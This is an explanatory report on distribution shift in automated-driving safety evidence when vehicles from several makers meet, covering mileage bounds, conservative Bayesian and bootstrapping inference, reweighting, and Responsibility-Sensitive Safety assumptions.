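# Distribution shift in safety evidence when several automated driving systems share the road

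## Safety evidence for automated driving and how it goes out of date

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human watching the road, at least under stated conditions. A vehicle that an ADS drives is an automated vehicle. The most familiar are robotaxis, which carry passengers through a city with nobody in the driver's seat. The companies that develop these systems, the makers, use past data to argue that their vehicles are safe. This data includes miles driven, crash counts, and results from tests that recreate situations from recorded traffic. Nearly all of it comes from roads where the other vehicles had human drivers. Robotaxis from two or more makers now share the streets of several American cities, and it is an open question how far evidence from human traffic applies when automated vehicles meet each other.

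### What an automated driving system does

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). Systems below level 3 can only assist a human driver, who has to watch the road throughout. Every ADS has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work. ANSI's (2018) summary of an earlier edition lists geography, traffic, speed and road type among the possible limits. Since traffic is on that list, a maker could in principle state which kinds of other vehicles its evidence covers.

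*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes automated driving as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect the surroundings, and the software combines their signals with a map to locate the vehicle and nearby objects. The software then chooses a path and plans a trajectory, which sets the vehicle's position and speed at each of the next moments. Low-level controllers turn the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The loop repeats many times, and the plan changes whenever the surroundings change.

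An automated driving system predicts what other road users will do after it senses them and before it plans its own path. A Waymo manager gave an example at a panel covered in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026): the system identifies a child in front of the car, projects where the child is heading and steers around them. Predicting the movement of other vehicles is harder because it depends on what their drivers intend. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated vehicle cannot access those intentions directly and has to infer them from movement, context and traffic rules. In practice, it estimates what a driver in that position usually does next, and so far those drivers have usually been human.

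### What makers offer as evidence

The simplest evidence is distance driven. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Tesla claims 3.3 million for its robotaxi service, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026). Mileage alone measures only exposure, and on almost all of those miles the surrounding drivers were people.

Waymo compares the number of its vehicles involved in crashes per mile driven with a human benchmark. It computes the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, weighted towards the districts where its own cars drive most. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo reports 0.67 per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, or 82 per cent fewer. Human drivers supply the benchmark, and they also drove most of the vehicles that Waymo's cars met while the company was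 collecting its own data.

Scenario tests put the vehicle into chosen situations, such as a car cutting in, and record whether it copes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose one such test for outside assessors and compare it to a driving-licence exam. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. To turn scenario results into a level of risk, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash in each scenario by its severity and by how often the scenario occurs, then adds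 up the products over the whole operational design domain. How often each scenario occurs has to come from observed traffic, which is mostly human-driven.

Simulation extends the same idea to whole stretches of driving. The second test that Liu and colleagues propose places the ADS in artificial traffic, which they generate from naturalistic driving data, that is, recordings of ordinary driving on public roads. They define the crash rate as

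$$P(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x)}\left[P(A\mid x)\right]$$

where A is a crash, x is one possible course of events in the surrounding traffic, and P(x) is how often that course occurs. Crashes are so rare that plain simulation would take far too long. The method therefore makes dangerous events more frequent and then weights the results back down, a technique known as importance sampling. The weighting leaves the estimate unbiased, but only with respect to P(x). If the recordings no longer describe the traffic, the procedure gives a precise answer for a road that has ceased to exist. Other simulators have the same dependence in cruder form: Rahmani and colleagues note that popular platforms move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories.

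A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The usual top-level claim, in the wording of *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum passed rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 and built them around a safety case. Those rules require a maker's system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that two earlier sets of rules, one from the UN and one from the European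 Union, also use a human baseline.

Human drivers are both the benchmark in this evidence and the traffic around the ADS, and either can change without the other. If the benchmark goes out of date, for instance because human drivers get better cars, the comparison makes the ADS look safer relative to human drivers than it is, but the ADS's own crash rate doesn't change. A change in the surrounding traffic can change that crash rate.

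### Two safe systems at a merge

Suppose an entry lane joins a city road and ends after 90 metres. Vehicle A, from one maker, is on the main road, and vehicle B, from another, is in the entry lane. They are level with each other and both travel at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), so B runs out of lane in six seconds.

Each system has a long record of such merges with humans. When A holds its speed, a human in the entry lane usually notices that no gap is opening and drops in behind. A's model therefore predicts that the other vehicle will probably fall back, which makes holding speed a good plan. When B signals and holds its speed, a human on the main road usually slows down. B's model therefore predicts that the other vehicle will probably make room, so holding speed is a good plan for B too. Both models are accurate, and both makers can show thousands of uneventful merges.

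Then A meets B, and both hold their speed. After four seconds there is still no gap and 30 metres of lane are left. To stop in that distance, B has to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared, hard enough to surprise whoever is behind. If both systems replan at that moment and brake equally, they stay level. Each also detects the other slowing down, as its model had predicted, so both will probably plan to go ahead. Emergency braking may still prevent a crash, but the two vehicles have used up most of their room in a situation that either would have handled easily if the other had been driven by a human.

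In both of the original records, a human helped avoid crashes by noticing what the other vehicle was doing and giving way. The makers' evidence covers c(A, H), the crash rate per merge when A meets a human, and c(B, H), the same rate for B. The relevant rate in the new traffic is c(A, B), for merges where A meets B. The first two rates set no upper limit on it without an assumption about how A and B respond to each other.

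Cavaleri and colleagues give a simulated case of the same kind. An automated vehicle avoids a pre-programmed car that crosses its path. When a second automated vehicle replaces that car, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each adjusts its trajectory in response to the other. This is one constructed example, so it establishes that such collisions can happen but not how often. Roughly similar encounters do occur on real streets. Infobae describes a Tesla publicity video in which a robotaxi brakes at night for another company's vehicle, from Avride, that was joining from the right.

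Two automated vehicles might well manage a merge better than two people, since neither is drunk or looking at a phone, and Waymo lists impairment and distraction among the main causes of fatal crashes. A system that gives way whenever the situation is unclear should also interact safely with most other vehicles. Two such systems can both give way and come to a stop, but this is a problem mainly for the traffic behind them. The merge argument is only that records of driving among humans can't show whether mixed fleets will crash more.

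### Stationarity and distribution shift

Using past data as evidence about future safety assumes stationarity, meaning that the process behind the data, in this case traffic, keeps the same statistics over time. Waymo relies on a form of this assumption when it pools the crashes of all its software versions into one rate, and when it says that its record builds confidence in similar results in new areas. Both steps may be reasonable. As Waymo notes, a company that split its miles by software version would have too few in each group to conclude much.

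When stationarity fails, the result is distribution shift: the situations in which people gathered the evidence differ from those in which they use it. Statisticians separate several kinds, and the crash rate can be written so that the difference shows:

$$P(\text{crash})=\sum_{x}P(x)\,P(\text{crash}\mid x)$$

Here x is a type of situation at the start of an encounter, for example "level with another vehicle, 90 metres before the lane ends".

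In covariate shift, the mix of driving situations, P(x), changes, but the risk of a crash in each situation, P(crash | x), stays the same. For example, a robotaxi service that starts serving an airport will meet more merges per mile than it did downtown. If the maker knows the crash risk of a merge and can count the merges, it can recalculate the total crash risk.

In concept shift, the probability of a crash in the same situation, P(crash | x), changes. In the merge of A and B, the positions, speeds and road are the same as before, but the vehicle in the other lane no longer gives way. Counting again how often each situation occurs does not correct the safety estimate, because the old risk figure for a merge is wrong.

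Performative shift occurs when deploying an automated driving system changes the traffic it faces, because other road users react to it. Suppose commuters learn that a robotaxi always brakes when someone squeezes in ahead of it. They begin to squeeze in, and the robotaxi now faces closer merges than any in its test data. This new distribution did not exist before deployment, so nobody could have recorded it in advance.

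The border between the first two kinds depends on what x includes. Suppose, for illustration, that merges with human drivers end in a crash once per 10 million, and merges with another maker's automated vehicles 10 times per 10 million. If 1% of merges are with the other maker's vehicles, the average is 1.09 crashes per 10 million merges. If 30% are, it is 3.7. A maker that records what kind of driver the other vehicle had will see a covariate shift, and can correct for it after seeing enough merges of each kind. A maker that doesn't record this will see the crash rate for apparently identical merges more than triple, with nothing in its data to explain why. Liu and colleagues include every later action of the surrounding vehicles in x, so in their notation even the meeting of A and B is a change in P(x). Whether the available data contain the new encounters matters more than which label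 is used.

### What is changing on the road

The number of automated vehicles is growing quickly from a small base. Tesla had 42 registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to state figures quoted by Texas Public Radio, and Waymo added 771 to its Texas fleet in six months. If automated vehicles make up a share p of traffic and all vehicles mix at random, a fraction p² of two-vehicle encounters will be between two automated vehicles. That is one encounter in 10,000 at a 1 per cent share and one in 100 at 10 per cent. Robotaxis gather where the riders are, so they should meet each other more often than random mixing would imply.

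Each new maker adds to the number of ways different systems can meet on the road. Three makers create three pairings, and six create fifteen. The systems also differ in basic design. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* explains that Tesla does without lidar, while Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, use it. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the newspaper that the best systems crash less often than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole. Engineers can learn little from a rival's good record about how their own vehicles will behave when they meet that rival's vehicles.

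Software updates change the traffic without adding any vehicles to the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's rule that a software upgrade, a major hardware change or a significant expansion of the operational design domain each requires a new decision that the system is ready. Those triggers cover Waymo's own system and where it drives, but not an update at another company, which could change how that company's cars behave at a merge. Bennett Jones notes that under the new UN rules an ADS may not rely on learning that modifies it in real time, so such changes at least come in distinct releases.

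New cities bring different roads, weather and driving habits. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities in September 2026, and that one of the three newest was Denver. The published crash comparison covers surface streets in five areas, none of which gets appreciable snow.

Human drivers also change their habits around automated vehicles. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) finds consistent patterns of this adaptation across a range of recent studies. Some people may leave more room for a vehicle they don't trust, while others may exploit an automated vehicle's caution.

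By late 2026, automated vehicles from several makers routinely shared roads in parts of the United States, especially Texas. In Austin, Waymo and Tesla carry passengers without a driver, and Avride tests with a safety driver. In San Antonio, Waymo had opened to all its app users by October and Tesla began service on 9 November; both cover parts of downtown and the north side. Waymo and Avride operate in Dallas, where Avride offers rides through Uber, and Tesla had announced driverless Cybercabs there for November. Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo and Tesla have also expanded to the Houston and Dallas-Fort Worth areas. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, puts Waymo's total at 15 markets.

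Waymo and Zoox both serve the public in San Francisco. *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Zoox's vehicles began running in Santa Monica in November, for employees and their friends and families, in a county where Waymo already operates widely. Zoox names Atlanta, Miami and Austin as its next public markets, and Waymo is in all three. Tesla plans to sell the Cybercab to private buyers. Once it does, the size of the robotaxi fleets will understate how many automated vehicles are on a given street.

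## Statistical inference from past miles when traffic changes

A record of crash-free driving limits how high a vehicle's crash rate can plausibly be, and the limit falls as the miles add up. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive before that limit drops below the human rate. The short calculation shows where a change in traffic undermines the inference.

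### The mileage bound

Suppose a vehicle has the same probability F of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of every other mile. Its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A dangerous vehicle would need a lot of luck to build up a long clean record. The 95 per cent upper bound on F is the value at which the chance of that luck falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-F)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{3}{F}$$

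The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is very close to −F when F is tiny. It also means that n miles without a failure give an upper bound of 3/n on F. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a maker needs about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has driven nearly as far, with 271.3 million driverless miles, but 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths.

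A record with no deaths requires the fewest miles. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million. A fleet with the human death rate would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20 per cent. A fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer at all. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is below the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

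All of this assumes stationarity, meaning that future miles resemble past ones. Kalra and Paddock leave this assumption mostly implicit, although they warn that the human benchmark changes (US traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013). In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) qualified a colleague's reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, adding that the comparison holds only under "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human fleet meets. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) requires the same match between past and future trips.

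### The crash rate as a sum over encounters

In multi-vendor traffic it helps to sum the crash rate over the partners that a vehicle meets, instead of over situations:

$$\lambda=\sum_j r_j\,c_j$$

Here λ is the crash rate per mile, r_j is the number of encounters per mile with partners of type j, and c_j is the probability that such an encounter ends in a crash. Human drivers are one type, and every other maker's system is a separate type. Crashes without a partner, such as hitting a kerb, would add a constant to λ. The mileage bound applies to λ. It limits any single c_j much less tightly, because a partner type with a high crash probability adds little to λ if encounters with it are rare.

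Consider a hypothetical fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a crash. It has one encounter per mile, and 0.1 per cent of its encounters are with another maker's vehicles. The upper bound on its overall crash rate is 3 in 100 million per mile. But only 100,000 of its encounters were with the other maker's vehicles, so the upper bound for those is 3 in 100,000 per encounter. Now suppose the other maker expands until its vehicles account for 20 per cent of encounters.

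| | Human partner | Other maker's vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in the record | 99.9 million | 100,000 |
| Bound per encounter | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| Bound per mile at the old share | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |
| Bound per mile at a 20% share | 2.4 in 100 million | 600 in 100 million |

The bound on the cross-maker part alone is now 6 in a million per mile, 200 times the old bound for all crashes together. The factor of 200 is the growth from 0.1 to 20 per cent. More generally, if the number of encounters per mile stays the same, the new overall bound for a crash-free record is the old one times the largest factor by which any type of encounter has grown. A new crash rate above that bound would mean that the old rate was above 3/n, and a crash-free record would then have had less than a 5 per cent chance. If a type of encounter never occurred in the old traffic,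 the factor is infinite and the record sets no bound.

The figure of 6 in a million is an upper bound, the highest risk that the old record can't rule out, rather than an estimate of the actual risk. It is high because the record includes only 100,000 encounters. The other maker's vehicles may be easier to share the road with than human drivers, in which case the fleet's crash rate will fall as they become more common.

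Very high crash rates would also be detected quickly. If the true rate were 6 crashes per million miles, the fleet would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one crash within 500,000 miles. A moderate increase in risk takes longer to detect. To bring the cross-maker part back down to 3 in 100 million per mile, the fleet needs 20 million crash-free encounters with the other maker's vehicles. That takes 100 million miles at a 20 per cent share, but would have taken 20 billion at the old share. Road driving can therefore supply most of this evidence only after the traffic has changed.

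Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they treat encounters as independent. If the two fleets mostly meet in one airport pick-up lane, thousands of their encounters will be nearly identical and provide little evidence about merges elsewhere.

### Pairings and pooling

Each system can encounter copies of itself and every other system, so k systems form k(k+1)/2 pairings. Five systems form 15 pairings. If each of the five makers is halfway through releasing an update, two versions of each system are on the road, and the ten versions form 55 pairings. Replacing one of those versions creates ten new pairings, one with each of the other nine versions and one with copies of itself.

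Separating the data by pairing quickly leaves few encounters in each. If 100,000 encounters between automated vehicles were spread evenly over 55 pairings, each pairing would have about 1,800, and a clean record would put the bound for each at about 1 in 600 per encounter. No maker could defend a safety claim with that bound, so in practice everyone will want to pool encounters from several pairings into one sample.

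The pooled crash rate is an average weighted by each pairing's share of encounters. It predicts the total correctly as long as those shares stay the same, even when the pairings' crash rates differ a lot. The prediction goes wrong when one maker's fleet grows faster than the rest. Suppose that 14 of 15 pairings have a crash probability of 1 in 10 million per encounter, and the last has 1 in 100,000. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 1.3 million, and a pooled record of 100,000 encounters has a 93 per cent chance of containing no crash. If the bad pairing then grows to half of all encounters, the average rises to about 1 in 200,000, more than six times as high.

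When the mix is changing, pooling data is justified only if there is reason to think that the crash probabilities are about equal. For example, if an update changes only how a vehicle parks, its maker can probably pool merges from before and after the update. It is harder to argue that merging with one company's planner is equivalent to merging with another's. Crashes are too rare to test this, so the comparison has to use more frequent events, such as hard braking or very small gaps. If two pairings have similar rates of hard braking, pooling them becomes more reasonable, but they could still differ in the rare cases that end in a crash.

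Statisticians can also use a compromise called partial pooling. The model estimates how much crash rates vary between pairings, then moves each pairing's rate towards the average, with larger moves for pairings with less data. This works when there are enough crashes to show the variation. If no pairing has had a crash, the result depends mainly on how much variation the analyst assumed.

### Reweighting old data

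When the mix of situations changes, the usual correction is to give each old observation a weight equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share. For modest changes this works well. If 30 per cent of a fleet's past miles were at night and 50 per cent of its future miles will be, each night mile gets a weight of 1.67 and each day mile a weight of 0.71. The price is some precision, which the effective sample size measures:

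$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. In the night-driving case it is 84 per cent of the original number, so the maker loses little precision.

The fleet with 100,000 cross-maker encounters does much worse. Each cross-maker encounter gets a weight of 200 and each human encounter gets 0.8, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 million to about 2.5 million. If the record contained only ten cross-maker encounters, those ten would have to represent a fifth of all future traffic. Each would get a weight of 2 million, and the effective sample size would be 250.

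If the old data contain no cross-maker encounters, no observations can be weighted to represent them. The formula still gives an effective sample size of the full 100 million, because all the remaining observations have equal weights. An analyst therefore has to know from some other source that a type of encounter is missing.

Reweighting a crash-free record gives a crash rate of zero whatever the new traffic looks like, because every weight multiplies a zero. A single cross-maker crash would count 200 times and raise the estimate to 2 in a million. The effective sample size also overstates the evidence here, because it assumes that outcomes vary about as much in every type of encounter. The worst-case bound of 6 in a million is what a fleet would get from only 500,000 crash-free miles.

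### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides the miles its vehicle has driven, a maker can draw on simulations, component tests and often a separate safety monitor that can stop the car. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with road data. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown crash rate before the driving, and then updates it with the results. But nobody knows enough to justify a complete prior, and when crashes are very rare, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor had to invent.

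*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor makes only a few statements they can defend. The method then considers every prior consistent with those statements and takes the lowest resulting confidence.

In the basic version, the assessor has confidence θ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal, a death rate of at most ε. The question is how confident they can be, after n miles without a death, that the rate is below a less strict limit p. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has just two points. For a clean record, it puts probability θ exactly at the goal ε and all the remaining doubt at the limit p. Doubt is hardest to remove there, because a vehicle that barely misses the requirement will usually drive a long way before it shows. For such small rates their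 formula comes to

$$\frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

where C is the resulting confidence. At 95 per cent confidence the left side is 19, and anyone can solve for n.

In one example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal, ε, is 100 times lower. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal, the conservative method requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the RAND method. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident, it requires 476 million. No distance can support a claim of a rate lower than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one. Deaths also increase the required distance far more than in the standard calculation. In a case with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles and the RAND method 5 billion.

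The theorem guards against an over-optimistic choice of prior, but it takes θ and n as given. If a maker's 90 per cent confidence comes mainly from simulations with human-like traffic, and all of its miles were driven in human traffic, both inputs leave out encounters with other automated systems. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange from December 2025, a researcher who had worked on these methods wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer still depends heavily on one's initial confidence.

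### Reusing miles after a change

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a vehicle that moves to another city, or that gets new software. The assessor adds one number, φ, the confidence that the death rate after the change is no higher than before. With n₀ clean miles before the change and n₁ after it, and with the best achievable death rate set to practically zero, the lowest possible confidence is

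$$C=\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon(n_0+n_1)}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon(n_0+n_1)}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-p(n_0+n_1)}+(1-\varphi)\,e^{-pn_1}}$$

The last term in the denominator represents doubt about the change. It contains n₁ but not n₀, so old miles can remove doubt about the vehicle as it was, but not doubt about whether the new conditions are worse. If θ + φ ≤ 1, the formula no longer applies and the guaranteed confidence is zero.

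Suppose that θ is 0.9 and the vehicle already has 69 million clean miles, enough for 95 per cent confidence under the old conditions. If the assessor is certain that the change did no harm, the vehicle needs no new miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor could use 90 per cent confidence in the engineering goal for the first assessment, but has only the weaker belief that the new conditions are probably no worse for the second.

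The number of new miles needed can rise again when the clean record is very long. With a huge n₀, the worst-case prior is one in which the vehicle was almost perfect under the old conditions, so it could be much worse under the new ones.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also allow prior confidence in the goal under the new conditions. In their example, a vehicle drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. They assume 80 per cent confidence in the goal for each season, and 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4 per cent without any winter data and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The winter scenarios replace about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter driving adds less and less.

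Choosing φ is the hard part in mixed traffic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify their value of 90 per cent by counting adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor light, which make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. This is reasonable if a given scenario is as risky in summer as in winter. It would not work for merges between two makers' vehicles, because they would be counted as ordinary merges.

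An assessor could still have good reasons for a high φ, such as the absence of drunk drivers. But a judgement of "probably no worse" counts for little in this method, as the jump from 19 to 170 million miles shows. Raising φ from 80 to 99 per cent would take direct evidence about how the systems interact.

Software updates reduce this confidence. If each update independently has a 1 per cent chance of making the encounters more dangerous, then after ten updates, such as two from each of five makers, there is 90 per cent confidence that none has done so. Zhao and colleagues also warn against relying on a good trend, such as a falling number of disengagements (moments when the automation hands over to a human driver), because a system that has improved over the years can still get worse with its latest update, which is the one now on the road.

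### Bootstrapping confidence

Other researchers have proposed a less demanding requirement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists several extensions of the conservative approach, including a way to connect it to staged deployment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) had already applied the underlying idea to airliners. When a new type enters service, the regulator needs enough confidence for perhaps six months with a small fleet, and those six months then help to justify the next six with a larger one.

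Bishop and colleagues work this out for automated vehicles. They start from P, the probability that the driving system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, it has some unknown chance a of surviving the period driven so far. After a clean period, the probability of getting through a further period k times as long is at least

$$R=\min_{0\le a\le 1}\;\frac{P+(1-P)\,a^{1+k}}{P+(1-P)\,a}$$

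With P at 0.9 and k at 5, the chance of surviving the future period is at least 94 per cent. The worst case is a faulty system that had about a 69 per cent chance of surviving so far and has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving the next five periods of the same length. To raise the lower bound to 95 per cent, P has to be 0.92. If the future period is only as long as the past one, a P of 0.82 is enough for 95 per cent. If it is 100 times as long, P has to be 0.95, so the clean record contributes almost nothing.

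Bishop and colleagues call the period that a maker can cover at its chosen confidence the confidence horizon. For a fleet of constant size, with P at 0.92, two clean months justify the next ten. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is

$$t_{\text{hor}}=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t_{\text{past}}$$

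One clean year justifies about another year and a half. If production suddenly quadruples after five years, the justified period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover.

These formulas use miles, but encounters between automated vehicles grow faster than miles. If all the fleets in a city grow at a constant rate and mix at random, encounters between their vehicles accumulate with the cube of time while automated vehicles are still a small share of traffic. The same algebra then gives a cube root instead of a square root, and one clean year justifies only about ten more months. A plan that looks cautious when measured in miles can therefore be much less cautious about these new encounters.

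Bishop and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the method. It assumes a real chance that the vehicle has no dangerous fault, which is plausible for a simple vehicle in a mine or factory but not for a car on public streets. For cars, they use this assumption only as an approximation for a small early fleet. A single mishap removes all the confidence. The method also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change, though they allow old miles to count after a change if the maker can show convincingly that the change did not reduce safety.

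They write that the environment on public roads will certainly change, if only because there will be more automated vehicles, and suggest that this may well make it more benign. They may be right, but they give no data, and a maker would have to show this before carrying its old miles over. Until then, it is safer to start a separate count for the new encounters. For the fleet with 100 million clean miles, and with P at 0.92, the bootstrapping rule seems to justify another 500 million. If only the fleet's 100,000 cross-maker encounters count as past experience, the rule justifies 500,000 more encounters, which the fleet would reach in 2.5 million miles at a 20 per cent share.

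## Guarantees that depend on how other vehicles behave

Unlike a driving record, a mathematical proof can bound the risk of encounters that a vehicle has never had, provided that other vehicles stay within the limits the proof assumes. The maker then needs to know only how hard and how suddenly other vehicles might brake or cut in, not how often they do it. But the people who choose those limits have so far mostly looked at human drivers.

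### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the company Mobileye, developed the best-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They rejected mileage as the main evidence of safety, partly because any change to the planning software would restart the count. They also ruled out guaranteeing that an automated vehicle will never crash, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. RSS is meant to ensure that the vehicle never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

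The simplest case is one vehicle following another in a single lane. The minimum safe distance between them is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. During that time the rear vehicle accelerates at no more than a_max,accel, and then it brakes at no less than a_min,brake. The front vehicle brakes at no more than a_max,brake. The plus sign after the bracket means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance.

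Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) and the rear one responds in 0.5 seconds. It may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² while it responds, and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear vehicle covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front vehicle stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 metres.

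The proof works by induction. When the gap shrinks to the safe distance, the rear vehicle can take up to the response time to react, then must brake by at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is just long enough to prevent a collision during this response, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. If all road users keep to the assumed limits and respond in this way, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the claim to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the following-distance part with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

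The proof is therefore sound, but the values put into it are uncertain. If the front vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the safe distance rises to about 45.4 metres. A rear vehicle that had kept 40.4 metres and braked at exactly 4 m/s² would hit it at 6.3 metres per second (14 miles per hour). In practice the rear vehicle would probably brake harder, and 4.4 m/s² would be enough to avoid the crash. But the original distance no longer guarantees that there will be no crash, and the rear vehicle cannot know what brakes the car ahead has. For this reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the values.

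### Where the assumed values come from

The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, lists what a safety model such as RSS must assume about other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes the list as a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. For example, the maker must assume some limit on the braking of a vehicle ahead. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only assumptions about motion and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. A separate IEEE document, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions.

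One way to choose limits for the assumed behaviour of other road users is to measure what people do. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) took values for four common scenarios from UniD, a dataset of recorded pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicles. It treats behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That rate is based on past traffic, so a braking limit chosen this way will be too low if a new maker's vehicles brake harder than almost any human in the recordings.

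The test conditions in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on highways, include assumptions about how other vehicles behave. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, but the regulation quantifies neither term, according to *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023). For a vehicle cutting in, the text in the legal database Lexploria includes two conditions: the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and it keeps its speed. An automated vehicle that cut in faster or braked straight afterwards would not meet these conditions.

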